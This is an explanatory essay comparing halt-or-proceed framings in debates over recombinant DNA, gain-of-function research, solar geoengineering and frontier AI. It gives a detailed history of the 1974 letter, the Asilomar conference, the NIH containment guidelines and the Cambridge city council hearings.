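# Why debates over risky technologies are framed as a choice between halting and proceeding

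## What is a halt-or-proceed framing, and what lies between the two?

A halt-or-proceed framing presents a decision about a technology as a choice between stopping it and letting it go ahead. It is common in arguments over inventions that might do harm on a large scale. Four such arguments are documented well enough to compare: those over recombinant DNA in the 1970s, research that makes pathogens more dangerous, deliberately cooling the Earth, and advanced artificial intelligence. In all four, people spoke of a ban, a moratorium or a pause. They often wanted something narrower than those words suggest, and scientists or governments then did something different again.

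### The four technologies

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have spliced together from different organisms, usually so that a bacterium will copy it. They mostly used *E. coli*. Some strains of it live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) feared that spliced genes might spread this way through people, animals and plants, with unpredictable effects.

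Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The dispute concerns work that makes infectious agents better able to cause disease, spread or infect new hosts. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that researchers do it to anticipate how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines. In 2011 teams in Wisconsin and the Netherlands announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu more contagious among ferrets, a common stand-in for humans. Critics feared that such a strain could escape and start a pandemic.

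Solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation modification (SRM), means reflecting some sunlight back into space to cool the planet, for instance by spraying reflective droplets into the upper atmosphere. Herzog and Parson (2016) write in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* that some methods could cool the Earth within a year or so at very low cost, but would do nothing about ocean acidification. Opponents fear that reckless use would do more damage than climate change. If SRM stopped suddenly, the warming it had held back could also arrive quickly.

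Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The gravest fear is that people permanently lose control of these systems. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, issued a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) pairs that statement with a call two months earlier for a six-month pause in AI development.

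### Asked for, reported, decided

Accounts of these disputes often confuse what advocates asked for, how others described it, and what anyone decided. In the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, for example, Berg's committee, acting for the US National Research Council, asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily hold off on two types of experiment. The first gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the second linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as the small rings of DNA in bacteria. For the splicing of animal DNA in general, the committee asked only that colleagues weigh their plans carefully.

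A day later, Science News' *Geneticists and Gene Transplants* (1974) ran under the subtitle "A Historic Call for a Ban on Research". The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* still describes the letter as a request for "a moratorium on rDNA research". Berg disliked the word, and in an interview, the DNA Learning Center's *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments*, he said "we didn't ask for any cessation" and recalled that the letter had identified many experiments that could safely proceed. Berg in turn understated the halt, since the printed letter has no such list and its signatories urged colleagues not to start the two types of experiment.

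The decision, reached in February 1975 at a conference at Asilomar in California, fell between a ban and a go-ahead. Most of the work could proceed behind physical and biological barriers matched to its estimated risk, while some experiments stayed on hold (Sundaram 2023, *Existential Risk and Science Governance*).

Gain-of-function research is a similar case. In October 2014 the U.S. Government (2014) stopped releasing new federal money for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, but it did not outlaw the experiments. When officials lifted the pause in December 2017, the *New York Times* headline was "A Federal Ban On Making Lethal Viruses Is Lifted". KFF Health News' *Federal Moratorium Lifted On Funding To Make Germs More Lethal* (2017) collected that day's headlines, in which the medical news site *Stat* more accurately called it a moratorium "on funding".

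Campaigners, like reporters, sometimes describe a limited restriction as a full halt. In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty on protecting species and ecosystems, adopted a paragraph on geoengineering in their decision *Climate Change and Biodiversity*. ETC Group (2010), which campaigns against geoengineering, called the paragraph a prohibition, though it listed the conditions and the exception for small studies fairly. Just Security's *Why a Global “Moratorium” on Solar Radiation Management Deployment* describes the text as a non-binding invitation to governments to consider the guidance. The article argues that people generally come to describe moratoria as stricter than their terms. Its other example is the 1982 pause on commercial whaling, which was meant to last until whale stocks had been fully assessed but became a ban in practice. Two examples chosen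 by opponents of a moratorium are weak evidence for a general pattern. The 2014 funding pause did end when a new policy replaced it, although it lasted three years and planners had hoped for less than one.

Governments overstate as well. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that some research should not happen "domestically or abroad in any circumstance". But CIDRAP reports that the rules apply only to federally supported research for now, and they include a board to review proposals for the kind of work the policy is meant to stop.

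### The ways a restriction can vary

Herzog and Parson define a moratorium as a temporary or provisional prohibition of a specified activity, "intermediate between consent and prohibition". When it ends, the activity may resume freely, resume under limits, or become permanently illegal. Its drafters must decide what it covers, who adopts it, whom it binds, and what ends it. Dividing these issues further gives six questions that apply to any restriction, and the answers differ greatly among the three decisions or requests above.

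| | Recombinant DNA request, 1974 | US gain-of-function funding pause, 2014 | Biodiversity convention decision, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it cover? | Two types of gene-splicing experiment | Projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals by the respiratory route | Climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity |
| At what scale? | Any | Any, though most tests of natural viruses may continue | All but small studies in a controlled setting |
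| For how long? | No date; a conference early the next year | Planned: under a year. Actual: three years | No date |
| Whom does it bind? | Nobody; an appeal to scientists worldwide | Applicants for new federal money; an appeal to everyone else | Nobody; an invitation to governments |
| Who decides? | Eleven scientists acting for a national body | The US government | The treaty's members |
| What ends it? | Better knowledge of the hazards, or a way to prevent spread | A new federal policy | An adequate scientific basis and proper consideration of the risks |

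The last row is often overlooked. A moratorium can end on a date, on an outside event (Herzog and Parson give the example of warming past 2.5°C), or by a procedure such as a majority vote at an annual meeting. A moratorium with none of these is hard to tell from a ban. In 2023 the Overshoot Commission, a group that studied what to do if warming passes its agreed limits, proposed a geoengineering moratorium with no time limit and only two broad conditions for restarting, which were enough knowledge and adequate governance. Legal Planet's *The Overshoot Commission Addresses Geoengineering* (2023) calls this "about as good as you can get", because nobody can write down in advance exactly what would be enough. That may be right, but it gives most of the power to whoever judges what is enough, and the Commission did not settle who that is.

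The word "moratorium" can cover very different proposals. Herzog and Parson found eighteen calls for a moratorium on climate engineering, a term they also use for removing carbon dioxide from the air. The people making these calls ranged from outright opponents to cautious supporters. All eighteen calls would have suspended large-scale use. The strictest would have stopped even the smallest field experiment, and a few were so vague that they could cover computer models.

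A total halt gives the strictest answer to every question: it bans all activity, at any scale, everywhere, for everyone, with no end. The opposite extreme is no restriction at all. Because there are six questions, there is no single midpoint between these extremes, and one rule can be stricter than another on some questions and looser on others. A six-month worldwide stop to all AI training is broader than a permanent rule against putting toxin genes into *E. coli*, but much shorter, so it isn't useful to ask which is closer to a halt.

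Even plans that look like a total halt are partial or temporary in some way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty with worldwide enforcement and deliberately conservative limits on AI development, but its proponents describe a pause, for which they think five years might be too short. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) surveys several "halt" plans. One would stop the production of new AI chips, another would cap the computation used in training, and a third would forbid superintelligence for two decades.

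*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that slowing or steering AI development requires largely the same monitoring as halting it. A government can therefore build the monitoring first and choose among the three later. This overlap also gives people who fear a halt a reason to oppose the milder options.

### Instruments between the corners

The options in between are familiar from other fields, and most real regimes combine several.

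- Graded containment: laboratories use stronger barriers for riskier experiments, as the scientists at Asilomar recommended.
- Thresholds: stricter rules apply above a measurable line. A government could require developers to report any AI training run above a set amount of computation, one of the measures that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) considers as a trigger for a pause.
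- Staged permission: regulators approve one step at a time, so that a modified mosquito goes from a cage to a small field trial to wider release, with a fresh decision before each.
- Review before funding: since December 2017 US health officials have let researchers apply for money to enhance dangerous viruses, provided that a panel finds the benefits worth the risks.
- Licensing: only holders of a permit may act, and the authority can withdraw it, as with the operator of a nuclear power station.
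- Liability: nobody needs permission, but whoever causes harm pays for it, as a manufacturer does for a defective product. Sundaram sees the limit of relying on insurance in these cases: no insurer can pay out after human extinction.
- Exemptions: a general stop has a way through it. In 2014 the head of a US funding agency could except research that public health or national security urgently required.
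- Stopping points agreed in advance: the organisers of a trial write down beforehand which result will end it, for example a modified insect turning up outside the test area.

AI companies have recently moved towards the options on this list. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed in September 2026 that evaluators work inside the companies and that developers coordinate on "capability checkpoints". The heads of three rivals, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, backed the idea the same day, though companies give up little by endorsing it until a checkpoint delays a product.

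### Off ramps instead of barricades

The best-known general case for the middle options is *Technology Governance*, a 2016 article in *Science* by Kaebnick, Heitman and colleagues, which uses gene drives to argue that precaution need not mean a moratorium. A gene drive is a genetic element that offspring inherit more often than chance would allow, so it can spread through a wild population. It might wipe out malaria mosquitoes, or invasive mice on an island, but it might also spread beyond the island.

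They wrote that any precautionary position combines some reason to suspect harm, some reason to think the effects uncertain, and a measure that these two trigger. How strict it is depends on how much harm and uncertainty it takes to trigger the measure, and on how severe the measure is. The common complaints that precaution demands impossible certainty and amounts to giving up on innovation are therefore fair against a rule under which any doubt triggers a ban, but do not apply to a rule with specific triggers and moderate measures. They answered the complaint that precaution is too vague to guide anyone by saying that it has to be worked out for each technology. They partly conceded that precaution is only fear, but countered that an "innovation thrill" is no better a basis for policy than a "risk panic".

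Their model was a National Academies report on gene drives from the same year. The report's committee rejected both a ban on research and a quick commitment to use. It recommended four constraints on any proposed release: open debate about values and about other ways to solve the same problem; public engagement; testing in phases, with criteria set in advance for moving to the next; and an ecological risk assessment. Kaebnick and colleagues described this as a route with "flashing red lights, checkpoints, and off ramps rather than barricades", and they expected the constraints to stop some releases.

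They were defending their own work, since all of them had been members or staff of that committee. Another weakness is that the constraints are about process and leave each project to set its own pass marks. Without agreed criteria for when to take an off ramp, a project can easily miss it. The argument also suits gene drives better than some other technologies, because their main danger comes with release and the laboratory stages are a fairly safe place to learn. With an enhanced flu virus, the experiment itself is the hazard, so the off ramp has to come before the first experiment, which is roughly what review before funding does. In *Precaution*, a reply in the same journal, Esvelt (2017) accepted the main argument but thought it had missed an obvious safety measure, which was to make the research open. Funders did respond to the report's recommendations, publishing shared principles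 for gene drive research in 2017, as *Taking stock* describes.

### A third position on the same line

A debate can keep the halt-or-proceed framing even when it includes a middle option. Scientists can now edit the human germline, meaning eggs, sperm and embryos, so that descendants inherit the change. In the Center for Genetics and Society's *Fast Forward-Pause-Stop*, the law professor Lisa Ikemoto described the debate over germline editing as a machine with three buttons. The psychologist Steven Pinker pressed fast forward, telling those who worried about dignity and social justice to "get out of the way". David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of the editing technique CRISPR, wanted a pause. Others, such as the geneticist Eric Lander, wanted to prohibit germline editing.

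All three buttons control speed. Ikemoto, who supported a moratorium, complained that the argument over them crowded out discussion of the release of edited plants and animals into the wild, of how inequalities of wealth, race and disability shape who gains from a technology, and of who takes part in deciding. Stirling (2009) argued more generally in *Direction, Distribution and Diversity!* that public argument about innovation narrows to "yes or no?", "how much?", "how fast?" and "who leads?", and neglects "which way?", "who says?" and "why?".

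So a pause can be a moderate position and still leave most of the choices open. Some of the instruments above address more of those choices. The gene drive committee wanted people to consider other ways of solving the same problem, and in 2014 the US government wanted reviewers to compare gain-of-function experiments with potentially safer approaches. Deciding to halt or proceed doesn't settle which approach is best.

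Judging any of the four disputes requires knowing which options were open to the people involved, which of them they used, and what rules resulted. An option was open if somebody had proposed it by then or another field was already using it. This test avoids faulting committees for missing options that people thought of only later. The rules should be classified by their content, whatever their authors or the newspapers called them, so a "ban" that applies only to federal grants is a condition on funding.

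## How did a halt on recombinant DNA experiments become graded containment?

The voluntary halt on recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months, from July 1974 until the Asilomar conference in February 1975. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, required the researchers it funded to follow a stricter version of the conference's graded precautions. It relaxed the rules in stages from the end of 1978.

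### A monkey virus in a gut bacterium

To make recombinant DNA, a scientist usually starts with a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry separately from their main chromosome. A restriction enzyme, which cuts DNA only at a particular sequence, opens the ring. The scientist uses the same enzyme to cut up DNA from another organism, such as a frog. The cuts leave matching "sticky" ends, so in a test tube some of the rings close up around a piece of frog DNA. A bacterium that takes up one of these rings copies it each time it divides, and soon millions of cells carry the same piece of frog DNA. Scientists call such a population a clone. The foreign piece usually increases the bacterium's DNA by less than a thousandth, according to *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, a 1983 account by Talbot, an NIH official.

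The safety worry began in 1971, when the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and his graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put DNA from SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 is a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. Mertz wanted to learn how animal cells control their genes and what part the virus's genes play in cancer, according to Yi (2025) in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. After she described the plan at a summer course that June, the instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object that *E. coli* was "a bug that grows in your gut". Berg put off that part of the work in the autumn, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* by Donald Fredrickson (1991), who was director of NIH when it wrote its recombinant DNA rules.

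The experiment could hurt someone only if several things went wrong in turn. A laboratory worker had to swallow or inhale the bacteria, which was easy to imagine when people still pipetted cultures by mouth. The bacteria then had to survive in the gut or pass the plasmid to other bacteria that could. Finally, the foreign gene had to make something harmful there, or the DNA itself had to get into human cells. Nobody could quantify the likelihood of any of these steps. Millions of people had already received SV40 by accident in early polio vaccine, with no sign of extra cancers, though Fredrickson notes that scientists still wanted a fuller study.

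There was also reason to expect escaped bacteria to die out. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) calculates that a modified bacterium that makes up 90% of a population but grows 10% more slowly than its natural rival would fall to one in a million after 207 generations. At one generation an hour, that takes between eight and nine days. Most foreign genes should slow a bacterium in this way, because it uses resources on something it does not need. A gene for antibiotic resistance is an exception, since it helps the bacterium wherever people take the drug.

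By 1973 Herbert Boyer in San Francisco and Stanley Cohen at Stanford had made splicing DNA much easier, and with John Morrow, another of Berg's students, they had copied frog DNA in *E. coli*. Scientists kept calling Berg for materials. *An Absolute Good?* (2025), an article in the history of science magazine Distillations, reports that when Berg asked them about the dangers of their planned experiments, he found they had not thought about them. In June 1973 participants at a conference on nucleic acids voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg.

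### Two deferrals and a warning

Berg's committee met for one day in April 1974 and sorted experiments into three groups, according to the teaching case study *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010). All eight people present agreed to defer work with new toxin or resistance genes and with animal-virus DNA. They disagreed about experiments with random pieces of animal DNA, a much larger group in which some looked far riskier than others, and their letter only urged care with these. They asked for no restraint on other work, such as moving harmless genes between bacteria.

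Even within the two groups, the deferral covered resistance genes only in strains that did not already carry them. When *Nature* printed the letter, a transmission error cut part of this qualification, and Ephraim Anderson, a British researcher who had studied naturally resistant bacteria for years, thought the Americans wanted his work stopped. He immediately sent the journal an irritated reply.

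Some members hesitated even over this much, because they knew of no earlier halt to a type of experiment in a new field. The closest precedent Peterson gives is a 1940 agreement among physicists to stop publishing results that might help Germany build an atomic bomb, though they continued their experiments.

The letter also contained a plan for ending the halt. The committee asked NIH to set up an advisory group that would test the hazards and write guidelines, and it called for an international meeting early in 1975. The committee could not enforce the halt, but people took the request seriously. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, stopped some of his own experiments and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum that argued for tighter limits. One company enclosed a notice with its restriction enzymes saying it supplied them on the understanding that buyers would not use them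 for the listed experiments.

### Matching barriers to risk

The Asilomar meeting ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, puts attendance at 155, including 21 journalists. Three working groups had prepared proposals. The animal virus group wanted to use the National Cancer Institute's existing rules for tumour viruses, which had low, moderate and high categories. The plasmid group had drawn up six classes, from experiments with insignificant hazards to those that nobody should perform for now. The third group, on DNA from animals and other complex organisms, mostly used the plasmid group's classes.

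Many participants disliked what they heard. James Watson, a discoverer of the structure of DNA who had signed the 1974 letter, called for an end to the moratorium without the plasmid group's restrictions. Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist and one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. Scientists understood the hazards little better than before. But the letter had also allowed the halt to end if there was a way to stop the molecules spreading, and scientists now had new ideas for doing that.

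The most important of these was biological containment, which Sydney Brenner of Cambridge promoted at the conference. Earlier discussion had mostly concerned physical containment, meaning cabinets, air filters and careful laboratory practice. Brenner wanted scientists to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A strain that needs a nutrient found only in laboratory broth will starve if it escapes, and a plasmid that cannot move between bacteria will be lost with it. Such barriers still work after a spill. The participants took to the idea quickly, and one group stayed up that night designing a safer phage, a virus that infects bacteria and can carry foreign DNA into them.

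On the last night the organisers wrote a provisional statement, and after the conference they revised it for publication. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, turned the principle of matching containment to estimated risk into four levels:

| Level | Typical experiment | Physical barriers | Bacteria and carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
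| Minimal | Moving DNA between bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Laboratory coats, prompt disinfection, no eating or smoking | Ordinary ones |
| Low | Copying DNA from a frog or another cold-blooded animal | As above, plus no pipetting by mouth, staff-only access, and safety cabinets for work that makes a fine spray | The safest available |
| Moderate | Copying random pieces of mammal DNA | As above, plus gloves, filters on vacuum lines, and air that flows into the laboratory | Only ones that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
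| High | Making a virulent human germ resistant to more drugs | As above, plus air locks, showers, and treatment of waste and outgoing air | Only ones that tests show cannot grow elsewhere |

A few experiments stayed on hold, including copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria whose spliced DNA could make something harmful. The organisers expected industry to want large batches, which they thought were riskier than small ones.

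This list is quite different from the one in the 1974 letter. Both include toxin genes, but dangerous germs and large batches are new. Experiments with resistance genes and animal-virus DNA, which the letter had deferred, could now go ahead behind moderate or high barriers. Berg's committee had only urged care with random pieces of mammal DNA, which now came under firm conditions.

The organisers called their containment levels interim and wanted the standards to be strictest at the beginning. Scientists would raise or lower the levels as they learned more, with the help of annual meetings. The organisers therefore asked for research on how long laboratory bacteria survive outdoors and whether foreign DNA helps or hinders them.

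### One experiment through the scheme

Suppose a researcher in 1975 wants to study monkey genes by copying them in *E. coli*. The usual method is a "shotgun" experiment, in which the researcher cuts up all the monkey's DNA, splices the pieces into plasmids at random, and lets each bacterium take up a different piece. At first nobody knows which piece each bacterium holds. Some pieces may come from viruses that lie dormant in the monkey's cells, and monkey viruses are more likely than frog viruses to be able to infect humans.

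Under the Asilomar scheme this is moderate-risk work, so the researcher needs inward airflow, safety cabinets and weakened bacteria. Once the researcher has picked out one clone and shown exactly what it contains, the rules loosen. The clone can be grown in ordinary laboratory *E. coli* under moderate containment, or in weakened bacteria under low containment.

In February 1975, however, the weakened bacteria did not exist yet, though the organisers expected them "in the near future". So the conference that ended the pause set a condition for this work that nobody could meet at the time, whereas the 1974 letter had only asked the researcher to think carefully. A graded scheme in effect halts any work whose required containment is not yet available, so for this experiment the move from a halt to graded containment made the rules stricter, at least for a while.

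NIH's new advisory committee met the day after the Asilomar conference, and NIH adopted the conference's proposals as interim rules. The committee then spent more than a year writing its own. Most people who commented on a 1975 draft called it too lax. On 23 June 1976 Fredrickson issued the final guidelines, which assigned each permitted experiment a level on two scales, one for physical containment and one for biological containment.

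The levels P1 to P4 describe increasing physical containment. P1 is an ordinary microbiology laboratory where staff follow good laboratory practice. P2 adds limits on access and cabinets for work that produces a fine spray, and P3 adds a separate area with inward airflow. P4 is a sealed suite or building where scientists handle everything through gloves fixed in the wall of an airtight cabinet.

EK1, EK2 and EK3 are levels of biological containment for *E. coli*. EK1 uses K-12, a strain laboratories had grown since the 1920s, with plasmids that cannot move between bacteria by themselves. For EK2, laboratory tests must show that no more than one in 100 million copies of a marker gene on the carrier survives outside special conditions. EK3 is an EK2 system that has also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates.

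For the monkey experiment, NIH required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, reports that nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system for approval. That left P4 with EK2, which was possible only at the few P4 sites. NIH had by then certified a handful of EK2 systems, most of them using χ1776, a weakened strain from Curtiss's laboratory. If the DNA came from monkey embryos, which are less likely to carry viruses, P3 with EK2 was enough. After isolating a clone and showing that it had no harmful genes, the researcher could move down to P2 with EK1.

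### Stricter without new evidence of harm

NIH also lengthened the list of experiments that nobody should do for now. It had six classes:

- using DNA from dangerous germs, such as those that cause brucellosis, smallpox and Lassa fever, or from tumour viruses of moderate risk;
- making bacteria that carry genes for very powerful toxins, such as botulinum toxin and snake venom;
- making plant diseases more severe or able to attack more species;
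- releasing any organism with recombinant DNA into the environment;
- giving microbes a drug resistance that they do not pick up naturally, if this could spoil a useful drug;
- growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that make a harmful product, unless the committee allows an exception.

The Asilomar participants had been willing to permit some of the resistance experiments. NIH told the public that its rules were considerably stricter than theirs, and the monkey experiment is better evidence of this than the example NIH gave. NIH claimed that the Asilomar statement allowed the harmless part of SV40's DNA to be copied with minimal containment, but the published text asks for moderate containment.

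NIH tightened the rules to follow the principle of starting strict and to answer critics who thought its earlier draft was weak. No accident or new finding prompted the change, and NIH wrote that there was "no known instance" of anyone creating a hazardous agent with the technique. Anyone who broke the rules could lose NIH money. Other federal agencies also adopted them, but private companies could ignore them because none of the bills to cover industry reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

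### The evidence that loosened the rules

Revising the rules depended on research, but the experiments that could show whether the fears were justified were often the ones people feared. Fredrickson recalls that scientists at Asilomar were "painfully aware" of this. A plain ban would have prevented these experiments, but under graded containment a laboratory could do them behind strong barriers and find out whether the barriers were needed.

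The evidence on K-12 was already fairly good. The strain usually fails to settle in the human bowel, but it can pass through alive, so it might transfer its plasmid to a resident bacterium. Singer's summary describes laboratory tests, under conditions like those in nature, in which such transfer was usually too rare to detect. Singer also mentions a person who swallowed a hundred billion particles of lambda, the phage researchers used most, after which none were found in the faeces. Specialists who met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 to review such findings agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease.

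They could have reached part of this conclusion earlier. Anderson and a colleague had presented data at Asilomar that K-12 rarely passes plasmids to other gut bacteria, and the plasmid group's report contained similar calculations. Fredrickson thinks the debate moved too fast for people to absorb this evidence. Few of the early gene splicers had trained in microbiology, so they were poorly placed to judge it. The Falmouth conclusion applied to only one strain, and NIH held separate meetings about viruses and plant diseases.

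Wallace Rowe, who sat on the NIH advisory committee, and his NIH colleague Malcolm Martin tested the original fear, that a gut bacterium could carry a tumour virus. They used polyoma, a mouse virus that can cause tumours in newborn rodents but does not appear to infect people. Their team spliced its DNA into plasmids and phages, grew these in weakened *E. coli*, and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection. Even a little polyoma virus infects a mouse and leaves antibodies in its blood, so the team could detect the virus by testing the mice.

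None of the mice that received live bacteria with the viral DNA in plasmids became infected. Some forms of the purified DNA were infectious, such as viral DNA cut free of the plasmid, but far less so than the virus itself. The results, published in *Science* in 1979, suggest that *E. coli* is a very poor way to deliver a virus. However, the study tested only one virus, in weakened bacterial strains, and did not address the other main fear, that bacteria might make a toxin. The 1974 letter would have ruled out the experiment because it linked animal-virus DNA to plasmids, but NIH's guidelines allowed it under P4 and EK2 containment.

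NIH had meanwhile begun to revise its rules. It published a proposal in September 1977, held a public meeting that December, and issued a new draft in July 1978. It mailed the draft to more than 2,500 people, received 170 responses and held a hearing. The revised rules, released on 22 December 1978, generally lowered the required containment, exempted the least worrying experiments, and put more people from outside the laboratories on the committees that oversaw the work. They also included a procedure for further changes, which NIH then made about every three months.

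In January 1980 NIH moved nearly all experiments to the lowest containment level. Distillations says the guidelines stopped being mandatory in 1981, but Talbot, writing from inside the agency two years later, says they still bound every institution with NIH funding. Talbot is the better source on this. NIH reissued the containment scheme "until further notice" in its *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1994).

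### Was it ever a choice between halting and proceeding?

Peterson describes the Asilomar participants as moving from an "all-or-nothing binary" to a range of possibilities. This is partly right, but it oversimplifies what was formally proposed, because Berg's committee had already sorted experiments into groups and treated them differently in 1974. The committee could also have used graded containment, which the National Cancer Institute was already using for tumour viruses. Instead, it asked NIH to write guidelines. Eight people would have found it hard to agree on containment levels for a whole field in one day.

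The two-way choice did shape how scientists argued. Some at Asilomar did not want to call any experiment hazardous, because they feared that the moratorium would become a permanent ban. Others feared that governments would ban the research if scientists seemed careless. Both groups found it hard to separate admitting a danger from accepting a ban. Grading separated the two, because a scientist could now call an experiment risky and still expect to do it in a safer laboratory. Berg recalled in 2008 that the suggestion to give each type of experiment a risk estimate and matching safety rules turned the debate around. He was one of the organisers and was speaking 33 years later, but his account fits what happened on the last morning.

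That morning Brenner asked the participants to vote on the sentence "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Hands went up all over the room. Although the motion was worded as a vote to go ahead, its effect depended mostly on the safeguards, which the participants then argued about until lunch. They also agreed that some experiments should not proceed. In the final vote on the whole statement, only four or five people were against, including Watson; the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who worried about guidelines "crystallizing into legislation"; and Cohen, who refused to support a text whose final wording he had not seen.

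A few people held positions close to simply halting or simply proceeding. Watson wanted the moratorium lifted with or without guidelines. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, wanted it extended, but only until the public had a say. NIH included a total halt in a formal list of options in 1976, when it considered refusing to fund any recombinant DNA work. It decided against this because other funders could still pay for the research and because the United States would lose its influence over safety rules abroad. It also rejected having no rules, judging each project separately without guidelines, and requiring a P4 laboratory for every experiment. It said the P4 requirement would amount to a ban on much of the research because there were so few such laboratories.

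### A needless burden, or a success?

Watson came to think that the moratorium was "a silly emotional response" to dangers that scientists had imagined. Later evidence supports him on the size of the danger. The rules also slowed research, because scientists had to queue for scarce facilities or wait for approved bacteria, and NIH admitted that the rules might postpone the benefits of the work. Researchers racing to copy the insulin gene were strongly tempted to cut corners, and Yi notes that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules during that race. By the late 1970s, according to Yi, complaints about regulation and patents were drowning out concern for safety.

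David Baltimore, another of the Asilomar organisers, said that "things would have been a lot worse" if scientists had not acted. Talbot reported in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones with no demonstrated hazard. This record alone cannot show that the barriers worked, since it would look the same if there had been nothing to contain. Falmouth and the polyoma tests suggest that this was the case, at least with K-12. The stronger argument for graded containment is that it let most research continue while scientists investigated the risks, and that NIH loosened the rules afterwards. By 1980 NIH was funding more than 1,000 recombinant DNA projects.

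The complaint about burden is weakest when applied to the 1974 letter, which was narrow and short, and to the Asilomar statement, whose organisers could not have known how the tests would turn out. It is strongest for the period from 1976 to 1978. NIH began by tightening the rules without new evidence of harm. After Falmouth, it took another eighteen months to relax them, although it had promised to review them at least once a year. Much of the delay came from consulting the public, who had had no vote at Asilomar.

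## What did the public argument over recombinant DNA add, and what was left out?

On 23 June 1976, the day NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, opened a hearing on whether to allow recombinant DNA work in the city at all. Scientists had spent two years working out how to do the experiments safely, and the councillors wanted to know who had agreed to have them done in Cambridge. Seven months later the council accepted NIH's graded containment, added safeguards of its own, and applied these rules to everyone doing the work in the city, including companies that took no federal money.

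### A notice in the classified pages

Harvard wanted to build a laboratory with P3 physical containment, the second-highest level. As Scheffler (2025) recounts in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of local gene-splicing rules around Boston, the university advertised a public meeting about it in a local newspaper's classified pages. The notice mentioned "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids" but not recombinant DNA, and few people came. Some Harvard biologists objected, and one said he would move his offices if the laboratory went ahead. Opponents invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to watch a university committee discuss the plan, and in June a Boston weekly ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard".

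The story reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to ease the parking shortage. But he also had a serious complaint, which was that his voters in industrial East Cambridge lived close to workplaces whose owners had rarely considered their health. He suspected that his father had died of a disease caught at work.

The podcast episode *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (Distillations, 2025) includes recordings of the hearings. Vellucci asked the scientists for a guarantee of "zero risk". Mark Ptashne, a Harvard molecular biologist whose own work was at stake, replied that no recombinant DNA experiment had ever produced a known dangerous organism. David Clem, a councillor, asked what Ptashne would do if one did. Ptashne said this was extremely unlikely, and Clem told him he had not answered the question.

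Jonathan King, an MIT biologist, argued that scientists could choose their own pipettes but that the decision to go ahead with the research was a question of social policy. He compared the NIH guidelines to tobacco safety rules written by the tobacco industry. Singer, who had pressed for caution at Asilomar, was surprised to be grouped with people unconcerned about the risks.

Vellucci proposed banning all recombinant DNA experiments in Cambridge for at least two years. Ptashne protested that this would stop nearly all the work in his department, including experiments that nobody had ever called dangerous.

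On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a much smaller measure, a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment. Scheffler describes it as covering all recombinant DNA work, but Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), written that summer by activists who wanted a wider halt, complains that work at lower levels was continuing at both universities. Time's *Doomsday* (1977) also describes a moratorium on P3 research, which Harvard and MIT agreed to.

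The council extended the moratorium until February 1977, which made it about as long as the 1974 halt. The moratorium probably delayed MIT's high-containment work by only about six weeks and Harvard's not at all. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports that MIT's P3 laboratories had been ready only since late December and that Harvard's would not be finished until June.

### The citizens' review board

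In August the city appointed a review board of residents, none of whom worked on recombinant DNA. Counts of its members range from seven to nine. They included a nun, an engineer, physicians, clerical workers, and Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist sympathetic to Science for the People. The chairman, Daniel Hayes, was a former mayor. The board met twice a week for more than four months and spent over 100 hours hearing testimony and deliberating. One member compared the process to a jury whose members wear one another out until they agree.

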